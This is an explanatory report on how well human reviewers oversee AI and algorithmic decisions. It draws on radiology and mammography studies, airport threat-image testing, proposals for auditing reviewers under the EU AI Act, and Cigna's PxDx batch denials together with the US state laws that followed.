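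Seeing the patient's history brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the experts' answer. Seeing the AI predictions brought them no closer on average, although the system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions did influence the radiologists, whose probabilities moved 18% closer to the system's. Having the history did not clearly make the predictions more or less useful, or the reverse.

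The gain from the history was small, about one percentage point of probability. It may also be slightly inflated, because the five experts who set the standard had read the history too, and it could have influenced their judgments. Still, the few new facts in the history helped radiologists more than predictions from an AI system that outperformed most of them.

The effect of AI predictions varied widely around the average. They helped when the system was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who had been correctly confident that there was nothing to find. A perfectly rational reader never does worse on average with more information, so the radiologists must have been combining the predictions with their own judgments badly.

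### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI prediction too little weight, about 0.26 where 1 would be correct, while giving their own reading 0.88. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The economists prove that underweighting alone would only have reduced the benefit of the AI system, so the second mistake is needed to explain why predictions made some judgments worse.

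Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist studies the X-ray and puts the probability at 40%. The AI system puts it at 30%. Assume, to keep the example simple, that the system took account of everything the radiologist saw in the image and more besides. The correct answer is then 30%, and the radiologist should come down. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent goes up instead:

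1. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and 30% is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The system's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by (3/7) ÷ (1/9), or about 3.9.
2. The radiologist's own 40% is the same as odds of 2 to 3, or about 0.67.
3. Multiplying 0.67 by 3.9 gives odds of about 2.6 to 1, which is a probability of 72%.

The calculation counts the same shadow on the lung twice, because both the radiologist and the system reacted to it. This error is called correlation neglect. Police make it when they treat a line-up held after a face search as independent confirmation of the search result.

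Real radiologists make a milder version of this mistake because they discount the AI prediction. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist in the example would end up at 50%, which is closer to the truth than 72% but still a move in the wrong direction.

In 22.5% of the experiment's assessments, treating the radiologist's own opinion and the AI's as independent led the radiologist in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI prediction increased the average error by about four percentage points. In another 25.1%, treating them as independent led the radiologist in the right direction without overshooting, and the average error fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, the direction was right but the radiologist could overshoot, and the average error rose by about three points. Together, these effects nearly cancel out.

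It is hard to predict who will avoid the mistake. Agarwal and colleagues cite a separate analysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained from AI. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, experience gave some protection. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Daniel Martin's study of the same chest X-ray data, found that radiologists with a more accurate sense of how often they were right gained more.

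Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This challenges the idea that a person should check every output, since checking sometimes made results worse. But their scheme assigns cases according to the system's prediction. If that prediction is confident and wrong, nobody looks at the scan, and nobody discovers the error unless the patient's later illness reveals it.

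### Judging before or after seeing the AI result

A simple remedy would be to hide the AI result until the reader has recorded a judgment. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this to trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. He calls it the easiest protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

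In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI result together with the image. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing the AI result and could then change them.

Readers who saw the AI result from the start were more likely to agree with it. When the system flagged a finding, they reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged the scan first. The table shows how often each group was right about findings that experts tend to agree on.

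| When the AI result appeared | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 96% | 62% |
| After a recorded judgment | 94% | 66% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but with so few participants the four-point gap on wrong results could be chance. The clearest result was that people seldom changed their minds. The group that judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those where the AI system disagreed with them. The system was correct on 94% of all findings, compared with 91% and 90% for the two groups, so many of the disagreements were probably the radiologists' errors.

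Judging first therefore seems to make readers rely less on the AI system but anchor on their own first answer, even when the AI result gives them good reason to question it. This may be acceptable when the reviewer's task is to catch the system's errors, but it is a poor tradeoff if the system is also supposed to catch the reviewer's errors.

The interface in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) stores the reader's diagnosis and confidence before showing the AI result, along with the AI result and the reader's final diagnosis. Because these records include the initial diagnosis and not only the final one, anyone who later learns the correct answers can also count how often the AI result led readers to abandon a correct diagnosis and how often it led them to correct a wrong one.

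### Two separate readings

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if they disagree, one or more radiologists look again. An AI system can replace one of the first two readers. The other reads the images without seeing the AI result, so the system can't influence where they look or what they conclude.

In a 2025 study, *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, Brancato, Magni and colleagues compared showing radiologists the AI result with other ways of reading mammograms. Twenty-six radiologists read mammograms of 150 women, 30 of whom had cancer, first without AI and then, at least 15 days later, with the AI result on screen. The researchers then simulated double reading by pairing the unaided readings with each other or with the AI result, and counting a case as suspicious if either result in the pair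 was.

| Reading | Cancers found | Healthy breasts correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 69.2% | 90.8% |
| AI alone | 83.3% | 89.3% |
| One radiologist with AI on screen | 84.5% | 91.8% |
| Two radiologists, separately | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist and AI, separately | 91.8% | 83.0% |

Radiologists who saw the AI result on screen found barely more cancers than the system did alone. When the radiologists and the system read the scans separately, together they found considerably more, because each caught cancers the other missed. Separate reading also produced twice as many false alarms, in 17.0% of healthy breasts instead of 8.2%. Some of this difference arose because either reader could raise the alarm. In a real programme, someone would settle the disagreements, which should remove some of the false alarms but might also miss some of the extra cancers.

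Even when a radiologist and an AI system read a mammogram separately, their errors are related. A single radiologist missed 30.8% of cancers on average, and the AI system missed 16.7%. If these misses were independent, both would have missed about 5% of cancers. Both missed 8.2%, presumably because some tumours are hard for anyone to see on a mammogram. Separate reading keeps one opinion from influencing the other, but it adds no evidence beyond the mammogram.

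The AI result can also regain influence when the two readings are compared, because whoever settles a disagreement sees both opinions and may favour the system's. The simulation had no such step, so it cannot show how large this effect is.

### Results from screening programmes

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD tested separate reading on real patients. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists could not see the AI result, and mammograms above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist and the AI system found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, a difference of borderline statistical significance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, also reports that the AI system alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

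Other programmes showed the AI result to the readers. The largest randomised trial, MASAI, covered 105,915 women in Sweden. Its AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists according to risk, and marked suspicious areas. The table combines figures from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a 2025 review.

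| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | Without AI | Recalls and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 6.4 | 5.0 | No significant rise in false alarms |
| National programme, Denmark | 8.2 | 7.0 | False alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% |
| PRAIM, Germany | 6.7 | 5.7 | 37.4 recalls per 1,000 with AI, 38.3 without |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | 5.70 | 5.01 | No significant change in recalls |

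Only MASAI randomly assigned women to the two groups, and the programmes used AI in different ways, so the rows should not be used to rank them. None of the programmes compared showing the AI result early with showing it late. But their results are all in the same direction, which is surprising given the experiments with wrong suggestions.

The two sets of results are compatible because AI systems miss only a minority of cancers. The system in Brancato's study missed about 17%. If relying on it lowers readers' detection of those cancers by 32 percentage points, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, overall detection falls by about five points. A rise of six or seven points in detection of the other 83% would make up for this. A programme can therefore find more cancers overall while its radiologists get worse at finding the ones the AI system misses.

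MASAI provides some evidence on how serious those misses are. If radiologists had overlooked many more cancers because of the AI system, more women should have developed symptoms before their next screening. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. The trial measured the performance of the whole workflow, so it does not show how often radiologists corrected the system.

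### What each workflow costs in time

Showing the AI result with the scan has no consistent effect on reading time. In the eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues, reading a mammogram took 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. AI predictions slowed the chest radiologists by about 4%. Readers in the British experiment took 25 seconds when the system marked nothing and 34 when it marked four or more areas.

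With other scans, AI had larger effects on readers' time, in both directions. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI raised a junior radiologist's median time from 107 to 122 seconds and a senior's from 89 to 103. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI cut the median time from six seconds to three without significantly changing diagnostic accuracy.

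The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image whether or not they were asked for a judgment before seeing the AI result. Individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The group that judged first also changed few answers, which suggests they spent little effort reconsidering. A procedure that made them explain each disagreement would probably take longer.

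Separate reading requires an extra human reading wherever one person now works alone. Where two radiologists already read every scan, replacing one with AI halves the number of initial human readings, though settling disagreements takes up some of the time saved. MASAI instead sent most mammograms to a single radiologist who could see the AI result, which cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Most cases therefore had no second, independent human reading, which could have caught a cancer that the AI system and the first radiologist had both missed.

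## Outcome feedback and planted errors: giving reviewers the right answers

Breast screening programmes eventually learn of many cancers their radiologists missed, because the women develop symptoms. But most people who review AI outputs never find out which of their decisions were wrong. Some researchers and regulators want to tell reviewers how past cases turned out or give them test cases with known answers. Reviewers would then have correct answers to learn from, whether or not they can see the case facts.

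### Walter's proposals for the AI Act

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, criticised the draft for relying on people to correct AI systems without considering that they might fail. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, made three recommendations:

1. Article 14 should acknowledge that people often find it hard to judge an algorithm's advice.
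2. Every high-risk application should undergo a test of whether people can judge the system's advice accurately and overrule it when necessary.
3. Where feasible, reviewers should receive feedback on the outcomes of their past decisions, so that they can learn.

Walter wants the law to limit or prohibit human oversight if a test shows that the oversight does not prevent harm or makes the harm worse. An office would then have to drop a useless review instead of keeping it as a formality. The final text of Article 14 partly meets the first recommendation by mentioning automation bias, but it does not mention feedback.

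### The dot-guessing experiment

Walter's case for feedback is based on an online experiment. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) asked 1,263 people in the United States to estimate the number of dots in an image. (A credence good is one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, such as some car repairs.) Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, and participants had 60 seconds, too little time to count them. They made a first guess, saw the image again with an algorithm's estimate, and made a second guess. They did this 16 times and earned more for closer guesses.

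The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas at the edge of the image and scaled up the result. Because the dots clustered in the centre, its estimate was always too low. Some participants received an explanation of this method, with the three areas marked on the image. Some learned the true number of dots after each round.

The table converts the team's logarithmic averages into factors. A factor of 2 means a guess was typically half or double the number in question.

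| What participants received | Final guess differed from the truth by a factor of | Final guess differed from the algorithm's estimate by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate only | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| The estimate and an explanation | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| The estimate and the true number afterwards | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| All three | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Without an explanation or feedback, participants moved their guesses closer to the algorithm's estimate in every round. Even those whose first guess lay between the algorithm's estimate and the truth moved away from the truth. The explanation made people trust the algorithm less, but they had no better estimate to use instead. The first image contained about 1,600 dots, the algorithm's estimate was about 600, and a typical first guess was about 400.

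Participants who were told the true number of dots did best. Walter's policy brief suggests this was because they learned about the algorithm and their own reliability. According to the research paper, however, they seem to have used the last correct answer as a starting point for their next estimate, without understanding the algorithm any better. For example, if the last image had 1,200 dots and the new one looks twice as full, 2,400 is a good guess.

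Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) were more cautious in *Advised by an Algorithm*, a later version of the paper. The harm from the explanation shrank when they left out guesses below 100, so they concluded only that the explanation did not help. They also noted that separating the possible benefits of feedback would require a group that received feedback but no algorithm.

The later version added 302 people who received both the explanation and feedback. In half of their rounds, the algorithm was accurate because the dots were evenly spread, and in those rounds people's guesses stayed closer to its estimate. This suggests they could tell when to rely on it. However, anyone who ignored the algorithm and guessed well would also have been closer to its estimate when it was right.

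Every participant could see the image, which was the evidence in the case. The experiment therefore shows that feedback can help people use evidence they already have, but not that it can replace evidence.

### What a reviewer can learn from outcomes

Suppose 100 of the benefits office's 1,000 flags involve seasonal employers, and 60 of those are wrong, as are 40 of the other 900. A reviewer who learns how past flags turned out could discover this pattern and reject every seasonal flag. That would remove 60 errors but create 40 new ones, because 40 of the rejected flags were correct, so total errors would fall from 100 to 80.

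Feedback cannot improve this reviewer's accuracy much further. The 40 wrong flags in the larger group look the same on the screen as the 860 correct ones, and the reviewer can learn from past outcomes only that about 4% of such flags are wrong. To find out which ones, the reviewer needs a bank statement or some other fact about the individual claimant. The reviewer needs the same kind of information to identify the 40 correct seasonal flags that they now discard.

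Feedback may still protect reviewers from trusting a system for bad reasons. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports an experiment in which people who learned the right answer after each trial tended to trust the more informative advisers. Without feedback, people tended to trust advisers who shared their biases. The differences in how much the advisers influenced people's decisions were borderline statistically significant. If the same holds for AI advice, a reviewer who never learns the outcomes may come to trust a system because it makes the same mistakes they do.

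### Planted threats in airport screening

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which they rarely find. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so many airports use Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into some of the images. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace its principles to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

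In cabin baggage screening, it works as follows:

1. The software places a stored image of a threat in the X-ray image of a passenger's bag.
2. The screener presses a button if they suspect a threat.
3. A message immediately tells them whether the threat was fictional. If it was, they inspect the bag again without it. If the software had planted nothing, staff search the bag.
4. If the screener misses a planted threat, a message tells them so.

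Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' detection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items past them. Screeners who caught more planted threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in their planted-threat score.

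Planted threats can therefore help identify weak screeners. But the study did not compare screeners with and without the software, so it cannot show whether planting threats improves detection. Seeing more threats may also lead screeners to raise the alarm more often without making them better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones.

### From planted cases to error rates

A useful test also needs harmless cases, because a screener who pressed the button for every bag would catch every planted threat. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how some hold-baggage systems provide them. Because these screeners work away from the passengers, the software can show them complete images of fictional bags, some with a bomb and some without. The bags with bombs give a hit rate and the harmless bags give a false-alarm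 rate, and the screener's sensitivity (d′) is calculated from the two. In cabin screening, an alarm on a bag without a planted threat might be a mistake or a real find, and the software recorded both in the same way.

A benefits office could do the same with closed cases. Suppose it adds 200 old flags to each reviewer's queue, 100 of them wrong and 100 correct. The last column of the table applies the resulting rates to 1,000 real flags, of which 100 are wrong, and counts both kinds of mistake equally.

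| Reviewer | Planted wrong flags rejected | Planted correct flags rejected | d′ | Errors left in 1,000 real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 200 |
| Ben | 90 | 50 | 1.3 | 460 |
| Carla, who has bank records | 95 | 5 | 3.3 | 50 |

Ben catches more wrong flags than Anna but is worse at telling wrong flags from correct ones. Even Anna raises the number of errors from 100 to 200, because she removes 80 wrong flags but also discards 180 correct ones. An office that measured only hit rates would miss both problems.

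The office can also estimate what share of real flags is wrong. Suppose Anna rejects 80% of wrong flags, 20% of correct flags, and 26% of real flags overall. If a share p of the real flags is wrong, then 0.26 = 0.80p + 0.20(1 − p), which gives p = 10%. This works only if she treats planted and real flags alike and the planted ones are about as hard to judge.

With 100 planted flags of each kind, the margin of error on Anna's rates is about eight percentage points. With 20 of each, it would be about 18. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats are needed to compare screeners fairly. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted threats per screener. If that number applied to a reviewer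 who handled 50 flags a day, 3% of them planted, the office would need about seven months to collect enough results.

Planted cases could also measure the value of independent access directly. The office could give some reviewers the bank records and others only the output and explanation, then compare the share of planted errors each group catches. Each planted file would need a complete and consistent set of documents. Testing reviewers who normally phone claimants would be harder, because someone would have to take the call as the claimant.

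### Tests in the EDPS checklist and proposals for compliance

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, includes similar tests for office work. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance. Its measures include:

- regular "anomaly injections", with a record of how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, as long as the exercise neither harms their performance nor affects individuals;
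- indicators such as the error detection rate and how often reviewers override the system, with regular reports to management;
- periodic tests of how reviewers decide without the system;
- audits of a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, that include different types of outcome.

The error detection rate is the most informative indicator but also the hardest to obtain, because the office has to know how many errors there were. It knows this in advance when it plants the errors, but for real cases it has to investigate a sample thoroughly to find out. The number of overrides is easy to count but, as the example of the blind reviewer showed, it is a poor measure of accuracy.

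Tests without the system can show whether its output is making reviewers worse, as the British mammography experiment did.

Auditors need case facts as much as reviewers do. With only the log, they can check whether a reviewer followed the procedure, but not whether the decision was right.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with direct tests. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have had training and whether there is a stop button. It takes little effort to use, but an office can meet every item even if its reviewers catch no errors. In a direct test, reviewers work with the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare forms of oversight in a controlled experiment.

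Direct tests require expertise in experiments, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests after the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining direct tests with checklists, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

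### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Feedback works best when it arrives before the work changes. Walter recommends it for stable settings, where the algorithm, the task, the data and the reviewer stay the same. That stability can be hard to achieve in child-welfare screening. The first version of the Allegheny tool forecast events over a two-year period, and the county replaced it after about two years, so much of the feedback on its scores would have arrived after staff had switched to a different model.

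An office can avoid the delay by using closed cases. It can run the current system on files from three years ago, ask reviewers to judge the outputs, and then immediately tell them the known outcomes. Old cases may differ from new ones, but reviewers still learn about the system they are using.

A harder problem is that some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Its reviewers hear about borrowers who defaulted but not about applicants they refused who would have repaid, so feedback may teach them to refuse more people. The missing outcomes also undermine Walter's simplest test of oversight, which compares actual outcomes with those that would have followed without human intervention. If the system recommended a loan and the reviewer refused it, nobody knows what would have happened had the bank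 made the loan.

The bank could lend to a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If there are 2,000 such applicants a year and 20 of the 100 who receive loans default, the bank can estimate that 80% of the 2,000 would have repaid, with a margin of error of about eight points. The benefits office could check bank records for a random sample of rejected flags. Both methods cost money, and the second intrudes on people's privacy, but they are feasible.

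Random decisions are much harder to justify when a mistake could leave a child in danger. Researchers can sometimes use chance variation that already exists, as the bail study did with the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. That can help evaluate judges, but a judge cannot learn from it whether a particular detained defendant would have come to court.

The decision may also change the outcome. Suppose a caseworker investigates a family, the county provides help and the child comes to no harm. The risk may never have existed, or the help may have removed it, and there is no good way to tell which in a single case. Counting the case as a false alarm in feedback would teach the caseworker to ignore similar families.

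### Answers that are themselves in dispute

Sometimes the "right answer" is another person's judgment, such as the decision to offer services in Allegheny or the experts' readings in the chest X-ray experiment. Reviewers who receive such answers as feedback learn to agree with the people who supplied them, even when those people are wrong.

Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and that a system cannot satisfy all of them at once. Anyone testing whether reviewers catch unfair outputs therefore has to choose a definition first, and reviewers who apply a different one will appear to make mistakes.

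An office can reduce this problem by testing narrower questions, such as whose wages an entry records, which is a matter of fact. Whether a home is neglectful often depends on judgment. For questions of judgment, several experts could assess each case independently, and the feedback could show how much they disagreed. That would be more honest than giving a single answer, but it would not settle who was right.

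### Errors that nobody plants or samples

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images to which software had added a threat. They judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of a bag or suitcase. Screeners might learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons.

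Airports can remove bad images and use covert tests to check screeners' scores on planted threats. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected 79% of the items in covert tests, which was below their hit rate on the planted threats. They advise replacing easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%, because the scores then no longer distinguish good screeners from very good ones.

An office that reviews AI outputs can test its reviewers by planting mistakes its system has made, taken from appeals and audits, which should be more realistic than invented ones. But the office can plant only the kinds of error it knows about. If nobody has ever compared the wage register with a bank statement, the office may not know that employers enter wrong identity numbers, and then its test will not include those errors.

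Auditing a sample of real decisions can uncover unknown kinds of error, provided the auditors have an independent source, but it corrects few errors directly. If reviewers leave 50 errors in 1,000 flags, an audit of 10% will find about five. The office can correct more by using each error to look for related ones. When auditors find that an employer has reported wages under the wrong identity numbers, staff can check every claim involving that employer. This doesn't help with isolated mistakes, such as a single typing error that puts a stranger's wages in a claimant's register entry. That claimant will have to appeal unless someone happens to check the file.

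## Health insurance denials and US rules on what a reviewer must examine

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer denies it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records. Doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed hundreds of thousands of denials without opening the patients' files. Lawmakers in several states have since specified what a reviewer must consider.

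### How PxDx worked

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, two news organisations, revealed the practice in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It worked in five steps:

1. A doctor treated a patient and sent Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software compared the codes with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered that procedure medically necessary.
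3. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for denial.
5. A medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, signed the denials in batches.

A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases, so anyone who stopped to open files would have looked slow.

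Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill because the test was "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, writing that his records showed no earlier deficiency, though nobody could have documented one without a test. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The second Cigna doctor had also cited his records, so consulting them did not guarantee a sensible decision.

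### Cigna's reply, and what its doctors could see

Cigna (2023) responded in July that the press had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after treatment, and paid 94% of the claims automatically. It said that PxDx denials made up less than 1% of all its claims, that a doctor could resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a denied service. Cigna also said the system was sorting technology that had nothing to do with algorithms or artificial intelligence.

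The person signing a denial faces the same problem whether or not a lookup list counts as AI. Cigna's fullest account of what that person saw is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit over PxDx. Cigna stated there that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". It also called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

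By Cigna's own account, its doctors had the data the system used, plus a little more from the same bill. The system's lookup list already uses nearly all the information in the two codes, so a doctor who compares the same codes with the same policy should reach the same answer, whether it takes one second or ten minutes. The doctor could catch a mistake in the list, but not a misleading code. Suppose a physician orders a vitamin D test because a patient has bone pain and a bowel disease that impairs absorption, but the bill mentions only tiredness. The codes do not match, and the reason for the test is in the patient's file.

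To catch more errors, the doctors needed the file or an answer from the physician who ordered the test. More time with the same screen would have exposed few more, although the short review time has attracted most of the attention.

Cigna compared PxDx to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, which also denies claims that lack an appropriate diagnosis code. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not reject payment on medical grounds. Software can establish that two codes do not match, and an insurer could then ask the physician for a better code. But an insurer that calls a test not medically necessary is making a claim about the patient, which the codes alone may not support.

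### How many denials were wrong

Nobody has published an error rate for PxDx. Appeals offer some evidence, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Nationwide, health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them, according to figures a California state senator cited in West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025).

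In May 2023, the chair of a US House committee asked Cigna for documents on PxDx. She noted in her letter that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to standard Medicare, appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, as ProPublica reported in a follow-up article. The figure does not apply directly to PxDx, which handled claims for cheaper services after patients had received them. People with strong cases are also more likely to appeal, so unchallenged denials may have been wrong less often.

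If patients had appealed 5% of the 300,000 denials and won 80% of those appeals, Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total. The other 285,000 denials would have given its doctors no outcome to learn from. Low appeal rates can therefore make a poor review process look accurate.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Cigna customers sued the company in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage the court had to treat the customers' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

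Cigna promised in its insurance policies that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise when it used PxDx, because medical directors approved the denials. The judge disagreed, reasoning that allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the policies.

A California statute also allowed only licensed physicians and other competent health professionals to issue such denials. The judge found that the customers had adequately alleged a violation, and added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. This reasoning concerns who made the decision and does not establish which records a doctor must open or whether a longer look at the codes would be enough.

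The customers lost on other points. The judge dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified policy terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six customers also lost their claims over the use of PxDx, because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not processed their bills and they offered none to the contrary. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named.

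In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary but denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case by 24 August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed that day. Two named customers, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, remained as plaintiffs. The parties proposed that the customers ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent everyone in a similar position, with the last written arguments on that request due in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, shares much of the evidence.

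### What California's SB 1120 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), usually called SB 1120, regulates software that insurers use to judge medical necessity. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings*. The statute covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid the law by calling its system a sorting process. The law firm Proskauer notes that the statute also applies to reviews after treatment. Cigna used PxDx at that stage.

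One part of the law concerns the tool. It must base its determination, as applicable, on:

- the patient's medical or other clinical history;
- the patient's individual circumstances, as presented by the provider who requests the treatment;
- other relevant information in the patient's clinical record.

The tool may not rely "solely on a group dataset". For example, an insurer could not refuse a tenth day in hospital only because most patients with the same diagnosis leave after nine days.

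The tool also may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide medical necessity, and they must do so by "reviewing and considering" the provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history, as applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances.

An earlier, weaker draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), would have required a physician to supervise decisions that relied on AI, which a physician could arguably do by reading monthly error reports. The final wording applies the duty to each patient's decision and lists what the physician must consider.

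SB 1120 comes close to requiring access to case facts, but does not clearly require *independent* access. The phrase "as applicable" may allow an insurer to argue that a cheap test requires no clinical history. The law sets no minimum review time and does not specify whether the physician must open the original record or may read a summary written by the same tool. A summary can leave out the one line that justifies the treatment, and the physician would have no way to notice the omission.

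Its reach is also limited because federal law generally prevents states from applying insurance rules to employers that pay for their workers' medical care themselves, even when they hire an insurer to process claims. Most Americans with insurance through a job are covered this way.

### Other states and Medicare Advantage

Maryland's HB 820, in force since October 2025, largely copies California's list of information that the tool must use. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, whether colleagues or software.

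Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, among other things. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision.

| Rule | Duty on the person | Case facts the rule lists |
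|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | Decide after reviewing and considering the listed information | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances |
| Texas, SB 815 | Make the adverse decision without an automated system deciding any part of it | None |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | Review each denial and exercise independent medical judgment | None |
| Medicare Advantage | Review each expected denial, with suitable expertise | Medical history, physicians' recommendations, clinical notes |

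Texas has the strictest limit on the software, but a doctor there could comply with the ban and still decide from two codes. Arizona requires doctors to exercise independent judgment, which would make it hard to defend signing 50 denials in ten seconds, but its rule doesn't specify what they must examine. California and Medicare Advantage give the most useful instructions, because an auditor can check whether the physician had the clinical notes.

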